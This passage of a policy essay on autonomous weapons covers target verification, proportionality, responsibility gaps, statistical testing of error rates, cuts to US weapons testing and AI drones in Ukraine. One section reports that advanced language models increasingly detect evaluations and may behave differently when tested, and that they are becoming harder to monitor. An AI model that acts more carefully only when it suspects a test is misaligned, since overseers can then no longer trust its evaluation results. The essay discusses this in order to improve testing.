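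Sari divides verification into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one assessed in the first three parts. The table shows who or what carries out each part for the Harpy and for Sari's hypothetical SPICE-250, which searches for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns.

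| Part of the duty | Harpy | Hypothetical SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People supply the library of radar signatures; the weapon listens for signals | People define the target types; the weapon searches with its camera |
| Judging reliability | People decide how close a match must be; the weapon applies that standard | The same, but the weapon compares learned visual features |
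| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Fixing on the individual target | The weapon, when a signal matches | The weapon, which also ranks candidates and tracks the one it chooses |

The Harpy does relatively little, since it only has to match a radar signal. The SPICE-250 has to recognise the right vehicle by its appearance and track it until impact. If it also changed its own target profiles as it learned, it would begin to change the category of targets that people had approved.

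With either weapon, the crew can't finish verifying the target at launch, because there is no individual object yet to verify. Sari concludes that the duty to verify continues after activation and that the weapon carries out the last part of it.

### Whether a machine may make legal assessments

The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but insists that a human must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. It reasons that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law can only work through people, who make the decisions and remain accountable for them. It also argues that the legal categories depend on context and values that nobody can fully reduce to a formula.

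That is why it treats the attack as starting at activation, the last point at which a human can make the assessment. It cites the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

Sari replies that this position leads to a conclusion the ICRC rejects. If only people may make legal assessments, and nobody can assess an individual target before the weapon finds it, every use of an autonomous weapon is unlawful. A few scholars accept that, but the ICRC would permit some of these weapons. Sari would instead drop the claim that people can never delegate legal assessments to a machine. Article 57 puts the duty on people without restricting the instruments they may use. Software could even apply the rule that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, if the weapon holds fire whenever its confidence is too low.

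This is a strong objection to the ICRC's position as worded, but the ICRC can answer it. It also wants a human to assess whether the technical processes are good enough for the attack to be lawful, and a commander can do that at launch. Suppose tests show that a munition almost never mistakes anything else for a certain type of hostile radar, and suppose any such radar in the area would be a lawful target. A commander who assesses both points before launching has made the legal judgement, and the weapon only applies it.

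That works for objects that are military by nature, the only ones the ICRC would let these weapons attack. It doesn't work for a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, because somebody has to judge at the time of the attack whether the bus is a lawful target. Sari would let a machine make that judgement too if it could meet the standard the law sets for people. For the ICRC, better software gives the commander firmer grounds for relying on the weapon, but a person must still make the judgement about the bus.

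On Sari's view, the duty to do everything feasible still requires people to check a target if they could feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. The ICRC adds that an army can't excuse a missing precaution by saying its weapon was too fast if it could have used one that left time for a human to intervene. Someone might therefore need to look at the picture from a munition with a working video link, at least until the software is clearly better than that person at checking targets.

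### Proportionality by machine

Verification mostly means establishing what an object is. Proportionality requires forecasting the civilian harm and the military advantage, then judging whether the harm would be excessive.

AI could become very good at forecasting harm, but it would have to forecast indirect effects too. The ICRC counts those that are foreseeable, so if a launcher stands beside an electricity substation, the attacker also has to consider the hospital that would lose power. The military advantage depends on the wider battle. Destroying a radar may be worth a great deal if it clears the way for an air raid that night, and very little if the raid is cancelled.

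Engineers can't test the final judgement the way they test recognition. They can find out whether a vehicle was a tank, but they can't tell from the wreck whether three civilian deaths were excessive for one rocket launcher. They could train software to agree with experienced commanders, but its agreement would only show that it had learned their habits, and commanders disagree with one another. The ICRC's insistence on human judgement is therefore more persuasive for this decision than for verification, and more accurate recognition does little to weaken it.

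Timing is a problem here too. Sari argues that nobody can weigh harm against advantage until the weapon has selected a target, so this duty also extends past activation. He sees three ways to comply:

- The weapon sends its data to a person who decides, which slows the attack.
- The weapon makes the assessment itself. There is near universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply and that current AI isn't up to it.
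- The weapon breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, so that nobody has to weigh anything.

Breaking off the attack requires the least advanced technology but gives up many lawful attacks. Sari also notes that it's harder to avoid all damage to civilian objects than to avoid all harm to civilians. A munition that aborted whenever it might damage a wall or parked car would rarely attack anything near a village.

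A commander could instead make the value judgement before launch by setting a ceiling on damage, for example that destroying a launcher justifies damaging an empty barn but not an occupied house. The munition would then forecast the damage. But the ceiling can go out of date, because a launcher about to fire on a city justifies more risk than one that has run out of rockets. A short time limit would reduce this problem but not remove it. Daniele Amoroso, whom Sari cites, thinks that settling the calculation in advance is legally adequate only for planned attacks by weapons that don't loiter.

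### Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly take the blame

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has made no mistake about the facts, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow finds nobody to put on trial for the aircraft's attack.

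The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people. If it learns from experience, it may also make choices the programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

Sparrow argues that the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander. The commander otherwise seems a better candidate for blame, since an artillery officer accepts responsibility for shells that land off target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way people would recognise as suffering. If it could, sending it to war would be as serious as sending a soldier.

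Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to bear the blame themselves. He believes that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, partly because the dead person's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He therefore thinks it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can answer for the deaths it causes.

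IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the argument depends heavily on what "autonomous" means. Sparrow's aircraft acts on something like its own beliefs and values, but he accepts that existing weapons are more like long-range weapons that sometimes go astray. A commander who launches a munition against rocket launchers chooses the type of target, the search area and the time limit, and can fairly be held responsible for those choices. Tight bounds help because they make it easier to foresee what the weapon might do, so the commander can less easily claim to have been surprised.

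Sparrow also saw that human approval might not solve the problem. A fighter pilot who relies on a computer's labels to tell friend from enemy makes the final decision, but may have no way of knowing that a label is wrong. An officer who approves targets ranked by software at headquarters faces the same difficulty.

### Why criminal law misses some cases

The legal version of the gap is narrower and doesn't require a machine with its own values. Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* that a war crime generally requires intent or recklessness, which means going ahead while accepting that harm may happen. Someone who programs a weapon to kill civilians commits a war crime. So does a commander who recklessly uses a weapon in a city when it can't tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

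Responsibility is difficult to assign for an unlawful killing that nobody intended or recklessly risked. A commander's order may have helped to cause the deaths, but Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that the law also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, which prosecutors will struggle to prove if the machine behaved unpredictably.

One possible answer is command responsibility. A superior who had effective control over a subordinate, and knew or had reason to know of the subordinate's crimes, can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish them. Crootof finds that this doctrine fits machines badly. A weapon has no intentions, so it can't commit the underlying crime, and nobody can punish it. A commander may also be unable to stop an attack that happens faster than a person can react. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), among other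 works, sees a loophole here for commanders.

Crootof also asks whether an unlawful attack by one robot would put commanders on notice about that robot only or about every robot of the same model. If the robots run identical software, the second answer seems right, since every copy has the same faults. A commander who learns of one such attack and keeps launching the weapon in similar conditions may well be reckless, and would then be directly liable, without any need to treat the weapon as a subordinate.

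This still leaves no one criminally responsible for the first mistake. Lawmakers could make negligence a crime, but Crootof is wary of that because criminal punishment should reflect moral guilt. If a commander followed the rules and used a well-tested weapon, a conviction would mainly satisfy the wish to convict someone.

### Making the state pay

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Pacholska (2022) argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that military AI may complicate individual responsibility but raises no unique issues for state responsibility. If a state's forces break the law of war, the state owes reparation, whatever weapon they used.

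In practice, it is hard to get a state to accept responsibility. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and the United States disputed the court's jurisdiction. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault, and the Navy didn't publicly punish anyone. Few families of people killed in wars have a government able to pursue such a claim for years. Asaro says in the Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* that a victim wrongly targeted by a system has "no real legal recourse".

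It may also be unclear which state should pay, and to whom. In a coalition, for example, one country might supply the intelligence, another the software and a third the missile. Zigane (2026) discusses this problem in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*

Crootof proposes a system of "war torts", modelled on the civil law that makes people pay for injuries they cause. States would owe compensation for serious violations by their autonomous weapons, and she argues for strict liability, so that victims would not have to prove fault. She thinks states might accept this more readily than an accusation of war crimes, because paying would not mean admitting to a crime. Many states already make voluntary payments to civilians their forces have harmed. In a later article, Crootof (2022) widens the proposal to cover civilian harm that was unintended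 and lawful, for which nobody is now liable.

Strict liability would give armies a reason to improve weapons even when nobody has been reckless. Suppose a type of munition wrongly kills 60 people a year and the state owes $500,000 for each, or $30 million in total. If $10 million of extra testing would halve the deaths, the state would save $15 million in compensation in the first year, $5 million more than the testing cost. Total compensation would also fall as the software improved, without anyone having to renegotiate a rule.

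But a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of war. States have also been slow to accept similar arrangements elsewhere. They have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have entered into force. And compensation wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to answer for the decision to kill.

### Whether better machines and records would close the gap

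More capable machines could make it harder to assign blame. Complex software can fail in ways that nobody foresaw. Crootof doubts that investigators could settle responsibility just by looking at the code, because there may be no single programmer who understands all of a large program. Asaro worries that as systems become more sophisticated and less predictable, commanders will feel less responsible for them.

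But machines can also leave better evidence than people do. Investigators can feed a weapon's recorded images into a copy of its software and see whether it makes the same mistake again. They can then change one detail at a time, for example by removing the pipes from a lorry's roof, to find out what made the software classify the lorry as a rocket launcher. They can't test a soldier's decision this way, because they can't put the soldier back in the same street with the same memories.

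Assigning responsibility would also require knowing who set the area and the confidence threshold, which version of the software was running, and what warnings the commander had received. A single-use munition destroys its own recorder, so it would have to transmit its data before impact, which jamming could prevent.

In January 2026 Human Rights Watch asked states to restore a requirement that the weapons' effects be traceable and explainable, but the adopted Geneva report omits those terms. The Senate's draft would at least require American systems to record how they choose targets.

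Records help most with repeated mistakes. If the log of an earlier mission shows that the munition nearly attacked a lorry carrying pipes, a commander who has read it can't call the next such attack unforeseeable. But this works only if someone reads the logs and outsiders can see them. The public still can't read the Pentagon's report on the Minab strike, and better recording equipment wouldn't change that.

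Accounts of the *Vincennes* incident disagree about whether the system made an error. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the crew overruled a correct system, but Crootof writes that the system itself labelled the airliner as a fighter, which would put part of the blame on its makers.

Greater accuracy can also raise the share of unlawful attacks for which nobody is criminally responsible, even as their number falls. Suppose today's weapons lead to 100 unlawful attacks a year, and a commander's recklessness is to blame for 60 of them, while nobody is criminally responsible for the other 40. Better weapons lead to only 10, one of which involves recklessness. The share without a culprit rises from 40 to 90 per cent, but the number falls from 40 to 9. Someone who mainly wants fewer deaths should welcome that, but Sparrow could object that nobody now answers for most mistaken killings. If the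 army responded by using the weapons ten times as much, there would be 90 attacks a year without a culprit, more than twice as many as before.

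## Testing: how much evidence a wider limit needs

Before an army uses a weapon ten times as often, or lets it search for ten times as long, it should find out how often the weapon attacks the wrong thing. That takes a lot of testing, because a weapon that makes one mistake in 10,000 encounters will usually make none in a few hundred trials.

### From the simulator to the field

Engineers usually start with simulation. For the imagined munition that hunts rocket launchers, they would test the software on recorded and computer-generated images, then fly a virtual munition over a virtual landscape. They could run 100,000 such flights, including situations too dangerous to stage, such as a school bus stopping beside a launcher as the munition dives. But a simulator contains only what its builders put into it, so if they never modelled a crane lorry with its arm folded, no number of flights will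 show that the software mistakes one for a launcher.

In developmental testing, engineers fly the munition, or just its camera and software on an ordinary aircraft, over a range with real launchers and lorries. Glare, vibration and dirt on the lens now affect the results, and the engineers can check whether the munition turns back at the edge of its area. But they still choose which vehicles are on the range. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, many AI components have become hard to test comprehensively.

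In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon under realistic conditions, often against people playing the enemy. The troops plan the mission, mark out the search area and read the display, so these tests can reveal the crew's mistakes as well as the software's. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with performance in operations. Software that recognises 99 per cent of launchers is little help if crews keep sending it to the wrong place. But operational tests are expensive, so armies run few of them, and the tests don't include real civilians, such as refugees.

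Live-fire tests mainly assess how vulnerable a system is and whether its users would become casualties, according to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's university for procurement staff. They provide little evidence of how well a weapon chooses its targets.

Lawyers also review the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges the treaty's parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews. The reviewers ask, among other things, whether troops can direct the weapon at a specific military objective. For an autonomous weapon, the answer depends on test results. If testers measured the false-positive rate only in open desert, the lawyers have little basis for approving the weapon's use in a town. A favourable review does not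 make any particular attack lawful, so the commander still has to judge each situation.

In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a paper from the UN's disarmament office, Unal and Richard (2024) say that states could also use contracts to require companies to review the legality of their own products. A company knows its software well and might catch a problem early. But it also wants to sell the weapon, so its review should supplement the state's rather than replace it.

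Directive 3000.09 sets no numerical pass mark for any of this. The Department of Defense asks for "sufficient confidence" and wants the standard to reflect the harm a mistake could cause. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing them to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, not avoiding all risk by never attacking. That is reasonable, but somebody still has to decide what failure rate is acceptable and how many trials would demonstrate it.

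### The rule of three

Suppose a weapon has a probability *p* of attacking each non-target it meets. The chance that it doesn't attack a given non-target is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it attacks none in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 100, the chance of it attacking none in 300 encounters is about 5 per cent.

Testers who see 300 encounters without an error can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is below 1 in 100. This means that a weapon with a higher error rate would pass the test less than one time in 20, not that there is a 95 per cent chance that the weapon is safe.

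For any number of trials, the testers need the value of *p* at which a clean run has only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. To show that a weapon makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000 encounters, testers need about 30,000 clean trials. If they see one mistake, they need about 47,000 trials in total:

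| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no mistakes | Trials needed with one mistake | Flying hours with no mistakes, at 50 non-targets an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 6,000 |

Testers have to set the rules before they start, because if a manufacturer can start over after each mistake, even a bad weapon will eventually get through a test without making one.

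The rule also shows how much more evidence a longer search needs. If the test takes place in the same traffic as the missions, the number of vehicles per hour cancels out:

clean test hours = 3 × hours per mission ÷ wrongful attacks accepted per mission

An army that accepts one wrongful attack in 40 missions needs 60 hours of testing without a wrongful attack to justify half-hour searches, and 600 such hours to justify five-hour searches. If it plans 1,000 half-hour missions and wants to expect no more than one wrongful attack in all of them, it needs 1,500 such hours.

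A large air force could manage that, because the camera and software can fly on an ordinary aircraft without using up munitions. Parts that can be used only once are harder to test. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 self-destruct charges fail, testers would have to set off about 3,000 of them.

The trials must also be independent. If testers film 30 models of lorry 1,000 times each, they have 30,000 encounters. But if the software's errors depend almost entirely on the lorry's model, the testers have only 30 independent trials. By the rule of three, they can rule out only that the software mistakes more than about 10 per cent of lorry models for launchers.

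### When the war differs from the test

Suppose testers recorded all 30,000 clean encounters in dry weather, but 5 per cent of encounters in the war take place in snow, where the software mistakes 1 per cent of non-targets for launchers. Even if it never makes a mistake in dry weather, its overall error rate is 1 in 2,000, five times the rate the tests seemed to rule out.

The testers could run 3,000 more trials in snow, and if all were clean, they could rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 there. But snow is only one of many conditions that vary together in war. Ten kinds of terrain, five of weather and four of light make 200 combinations, and 3,000 trials in each would come to 600,000. An army that can't run that many could forbid the munition to attack in snow. A limit on where and when a weapon may attack can thus replace some of the evidence, and an army that wants to remove the limit has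 to supply that evidence.

An enemy that adapts is a bigger problem for the rule because it deliberately looks for the weapon's mistakes. Suppose one pattern of painted panels in 10,000 makes an ordinary lorry look like a launcher to the software. Testers who try 300 patterns at random have about a 3 per cent chance of finding one that works. An enemy that tries 10,000 on similar software has a 63 per cent chance. If it finds one, it can put that pattern on every lorry it wants to use as a decoy, and the average error rate over all patterns becomes irrelevant.

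Directive 3000.09 requires testing the weapon against such an enemy. An army can do this by having its own experts try to fool the weapon. If they fail after six weeks of trying, that is evidence that the weapon is hard to fool, but it doesn't produce an error rate. An enemy may have more time, or may capture a munition and take it apart.

An army that discovers an enemy trick that works against its weapon has to reprogram the weapon quickly. But each change makes the earlier test results less reliable as evidence about the new version.

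If engineers update the software every month, flying 600 hours for each version would keep one aircraft in the air 25 days out of 30. Engineers can save most of this time by replaying recorded encounters, since a computer might process 30,000 of them in a few hours. They can also run the old and new versions on the same recordings and have people examine only the cases where the results differ, perhaps ten of the 30,000.

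But replays can't show what the camera would have recorded if the new version had steered the munition elsewhere. And if engineers keep adjusting the software until it passes on the same recordings, it may end up fitted to those recordings without getting better at recognising launchers. An independent tester therefore needs to keep some recordings secret and add new ones regularly.

An update can also lower the average error rate while creating a serious new danger. For example, the old version might have made ten mistakes on various kinds of lorry, while the new one makes five, all on ambulances.

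Under the directive, testers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features, using automated tools where feasible. If an update gives the weapon a new operating state, such as a mode for searching without satellite navigation, that state may need further tests. Changes to how the weapon switches between modes may require another operational test of the whole system. Matching the tests to the change is sensible, because a full test after every update would leave crews using software with known faults. This works best if engineers keep the geofence and time-out in separate code that updates to the recognition software can't alter.

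### A smaller test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failed in tests. The office oversees tests of major weapons and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. It is the main check on the military services, which run the tests and want the weapons.

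The Department of Defense had been expanding its guidance on testing AI. Its manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), took effect that December. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in February.

Three months later, Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilian posts. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops.

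*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, GAO, reports that the testing office had 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026. Its land weapons group fell from 19 posts to four, then rose to five. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 weapon programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. A letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), puts the cuts at about 74 per cent of staff and almost 80 per cent of the budget.

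In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former defence officials said the cuts to the Pentagon's test office could speed up the fielding of weapons but might remove critical independent oversight. Each claim has some support. The GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff said they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. The office also lost access to test data for about two months because the reorganisation halted a support contract.

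Staff also worried that the services might use a faster procurement route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some tests. According to Senator Warren's office, only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route were on the test office's oversight list in February 2026. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing whichever route a weapon takes, but a service can more easily fall short of that requirement if nobody outside it checks the results.

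The two-thirds budget cut that the Arms Control Association reported would come on top of these reductions. Under the directive, the test office sets standards for collecting data on autonomous weapons after they enter service and decides when software changes require extra tests. If engineers update weapons more often, the office will have more of this work and fewer people to do it.

Outsiders can also check less for themselves now, because the office's unclassified annual reports on major weapons were gone from its website by the end of July 2026. The letter asks the Pentagon to restore them and says that none of the 13 recommendations in an earlier GAO report on testing policy had been addressed by August. Without published results, the public can't tell how many clean trials support an army's decision to widen a limit.

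### Recognition software and general-purpose models

Testers can count the mistakes recognition software makes because they know what is in each image they show it. A general-purpose model such as Claude can summarise intelligence, plan a route or direct other software, and nobody can list everything a user might ask of it. Some of its mistakes, such as omissions from a summary, are also hard to count.

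The rule of three still works for a general-purpose model if an army freezes the model, fixes the task and agrees on what counts as a mistake. But 30,000 correct answers about whether a building is on a protected list are weak evidence of how the same model would choose between three launchers.

The difference matters more as these models become better at controlling machines. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the AI model comparison firm Artificial Analysis, includes an early test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the physical world. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with a score of 79. The firm says models from OpenAI and Anthropic can now do most of the test's basic tasks.

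The same model often guesses when it should decline to answer. The firm asks models factual questions on a broad range of topics and measures how many of the questions they fail to answer correctly get a wrong answer instead of a refusal. At maximum effort, the rate was 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. If Astra answered 80 questions out of 100 correctly, it would therefore answer about 12 of the other 20 wrongly and decline about eight. Only one model gave more correct answers than Astra, so a model that answers many questions correctly evidently won't always decline the ones it can't.

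These figures are of little use for judging recognition software, which classifies images and can be set to hold fire below a certain score. They are more relevant when an officer at headquarters asks a model whether a former naval building is still in military use. The officer needs to be told if the records don't settle the question, so testers should include cases with insufficient evidence and check whether the model's answers state that it is insufficient. Artificial Analysis also publishes a combined score that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. A weapon test could treat holding fire the same way, but it would also need to measure missed targets, because a munition could avoid all wrongful attacks by never firing.

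The most advanced models are also becoming harder to check. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Some models also suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's internal investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to be the most situationally aware of its recent models.

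There is some evidence that suspecting a test can change how a model behaves, though it need not. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge found signs in the model's internal activity that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether the tests make the model look safer than it is, or by how much.

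There is no reason to think a narrow recogniser for rocket launchers would detect that it was being tested and change its behaviour. It might do better on a test range because the range looks like its training images, but testers can fix that by using other places. A general-purpose model directing a group of munitions, however, might detect signs of a test, such as villages without children or radio messages that sound scripted. If it acted more carefully as a result, 30,000 clean trials would measure only how it behaves when it detects those signs.

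Testers could look for this effect by running the same scenario with and without the clues. They could also insert invented cases into a headquarters model's ordinary work, as long as no real strike could follow. Neither method proves that the model behaves the same in war. But if its choices changed when the clues were removed, the army would have good reason not to rely on the original results.

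### Proofs, simulators and combat records

People who want wider limits can point to other kinds of evidence, such as formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Engineers could prove, for instance, that the software never arms the warhead when the munition's estimated position is outside the search area or its two hours are up. Even a million trials could not establish that. If AI makes these proofs easier to write, engineers could also repeat them after every update.

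But a proof about the program doesn't guarantee that the weapon's position estimate is right, for example because an enemy may be faking satellite signals. Target recognition is harder to verify because nobody can write down exactly what makes an image show a launcher in all conditions. Engineers can prove that small changes to the pixels of a particular image won't change its label, but that proof doesn't cover a lorry with an unfamiliar load. So formal verification is more useful for making limits on area, time and number of attacks dependable than for showing that an army can relax them.

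Better simulators could generate rare scenes and let engineers find many faults before a live trial. Suppose the software makes one mistake in 1,000 encounters, and simulation helps engineers remove the causes of nine-tenths of these mistakes. The rate then falls to 1 in 10,000. But the engineers can't confirm the new rate with the simulator alone, because the remaining mistakes come from things it doesn't reproduce. The test office, DOT&E, also says that digital models must be validated and updated with live data.

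Live trials could also take less time. CNAS recommends adapting test-safety rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because an uncrewed vehicle that fails poses a different risk to human lives than a crewed one does. If the adapted rules let testers fly more often, they could reach 30,000 encounters sooner.

Combat gives the most realistic data because it involves real civilians and an enemy trying to win. A munition's recordings might show that it had passed thousands of lorries without attacking any. The Senate's proposed repository of failures and near misses would help reviewers use such records.

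Combat records have serious gaps, though. After a strike behind enemy lines, often nobody can examine the wreck, so the army may count a burnt-out lorry as a launcher. The records also come only from missions within the existing limits. A thousand error-free searches of empty countryside are little evidence that the weapon could safely search a town. An army that started searching towns to collect the missing data would be testing the weapon on the people who live there.

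An army could avoid that by running the software on reconnaissance drones that can't fire. The software would record what it would have attacked, and analysts would later check those choices against other intelligence. This could supply thousands of encounters in real towns without any wrongful attacks, and engineers could test each update the same way. The tests would provide less evidence of how the weapon copes with deception, because an enemy has little reason to work on fooling software that isn't yet attacking anything.

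## Military pressure, escalation and spread

An army that loses trucks and soldiers every day may not wait for 30,000 trials without a failure. By October 2025, drones accounted for nearly 85 per cent of enemy targets destroyed on the front line in Ukraine and 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties, according to OSW (2025). Both armies want drones that keep working without a pilot, for reasons that have little to do with civilian harm.

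### Jamming, mass and speed

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it over a live video link, so jamming usually wastes the drone. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) recounts that Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak who flew with a Ukrainian team in the winter of 2024–25, came home disillusioned with drones that Russia could easily jam. By mid-2026, Russian jamming had failed to keep up with AI guidance that needs no link, according to RSIS (2026).

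Jamming is only part of the reason, though. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer in Ukraine's Azov corps estimates that jamming makes up about 10 per cent of efforts against drones. The rest includes nets, interceptor drones and hundreds of people with shotguns. He says AI also helps operators navigate, identify targets and launch several drones at once.

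That last benefit matters because crews are scarce. Army Technology (2026) reports that Ukraine claims 819,737 drone strikes in 2025, or about 2,250 a day. According to CSIS, a typical strike with a single drone takes a crew of three to six people.

Speed matters most in defence. Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025. The Ukrainian manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step.

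These pressures don't always require a weapon to choose its own targets. Both armies also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, although its weight cuts their range and payload. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russia has fitted long-range drones that attack Kyiv with cameras and mesh radios, which pass signals from one drone to the next. Both methods can keep a person in contact with the weapon.

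### What Ukraine and Russia have fielded

Much of the AI on these drones guides them to a target that a person has already chosen. The pilot finds a truck on the video and locks the software onto it, and the drone follows the truck even if its link to the pilot breaks. A drone that works this way is a semi-autonomous weapon. Ukraine's TFL-1 module guides a drone this way over the last 400 to 500 metres, according to Velhan in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*.

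Russia's Molniya drone uses an even simpler method. After the operator locks on to a moving object that stands out from the background, the software follows it without recognising what it is. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with 400 of the more expensive Lancets, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

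Weapons with such guidance can still hit the wrong thing. Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet drone locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes the footage and concludes that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale by June 2025.

A year later, Ukraine was using them in large numbers. An unnamed defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) said Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 of the American-made munitions at targets inside Russia in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting.

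The Hornets' software marks and ranks vehicles, and an operator then approves the attack, according to the German newspaper BILD, as cited in United24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*. The Azov officer says his unit's drones can complete an attack alone, but that unit policy leaves the decision to the operator. Like Anduril's Altius, these drones would probably still count as autonomous under the Geneva report.

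The Russian V2U, which carries a warhead of up to 3 kg, is the best-documented candidate for a drone that selects its own targets. By May 2025 Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, and reports said they needed no operator to authorise a strike. But Ukrainian intelligence said operators could use a mobile network to take manual control, according to United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says it is unclear what the developers trained the drones to attack.

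CSIS has stronger evidence from later wrecks. V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have steered them in flight. The later drones also carried a computer able to run recognition software. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

The missing modem shows that no operator was controlling the drone in flight, but not that the drone selected its target, because a crew could have loaded a location before launch. CSIS also describes a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. The first known V2Us without modems came later, so an operator may have been involved.

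In another CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", but they later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements are compatible if the first refers to a drone that plans its whole mission from a goal, because a weapon can select and attack targets without planning its whole mission.

The evidence for other systems is weaker. According to TechSpot's *Russia field testing new AI drone powered by Nvidia*, Ukraine says that a Russian Shahed variant, the MS001, identifies and ranks targets itself, but the wreck contained a radio modem, which could have linked it to an operator.

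On 2 December 2026, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs, killing nine people and injuring 47. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that jamming had blocked satellite navigation and radio control, leaving the drones to pick targets with their onboard systems (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026)). He pointed to the scattered pattern of the attacks, which damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy. Drones that had lost their way might leave a similar pattern. If he is right, the drones continued the attack after jamming had cut off their operators' control.

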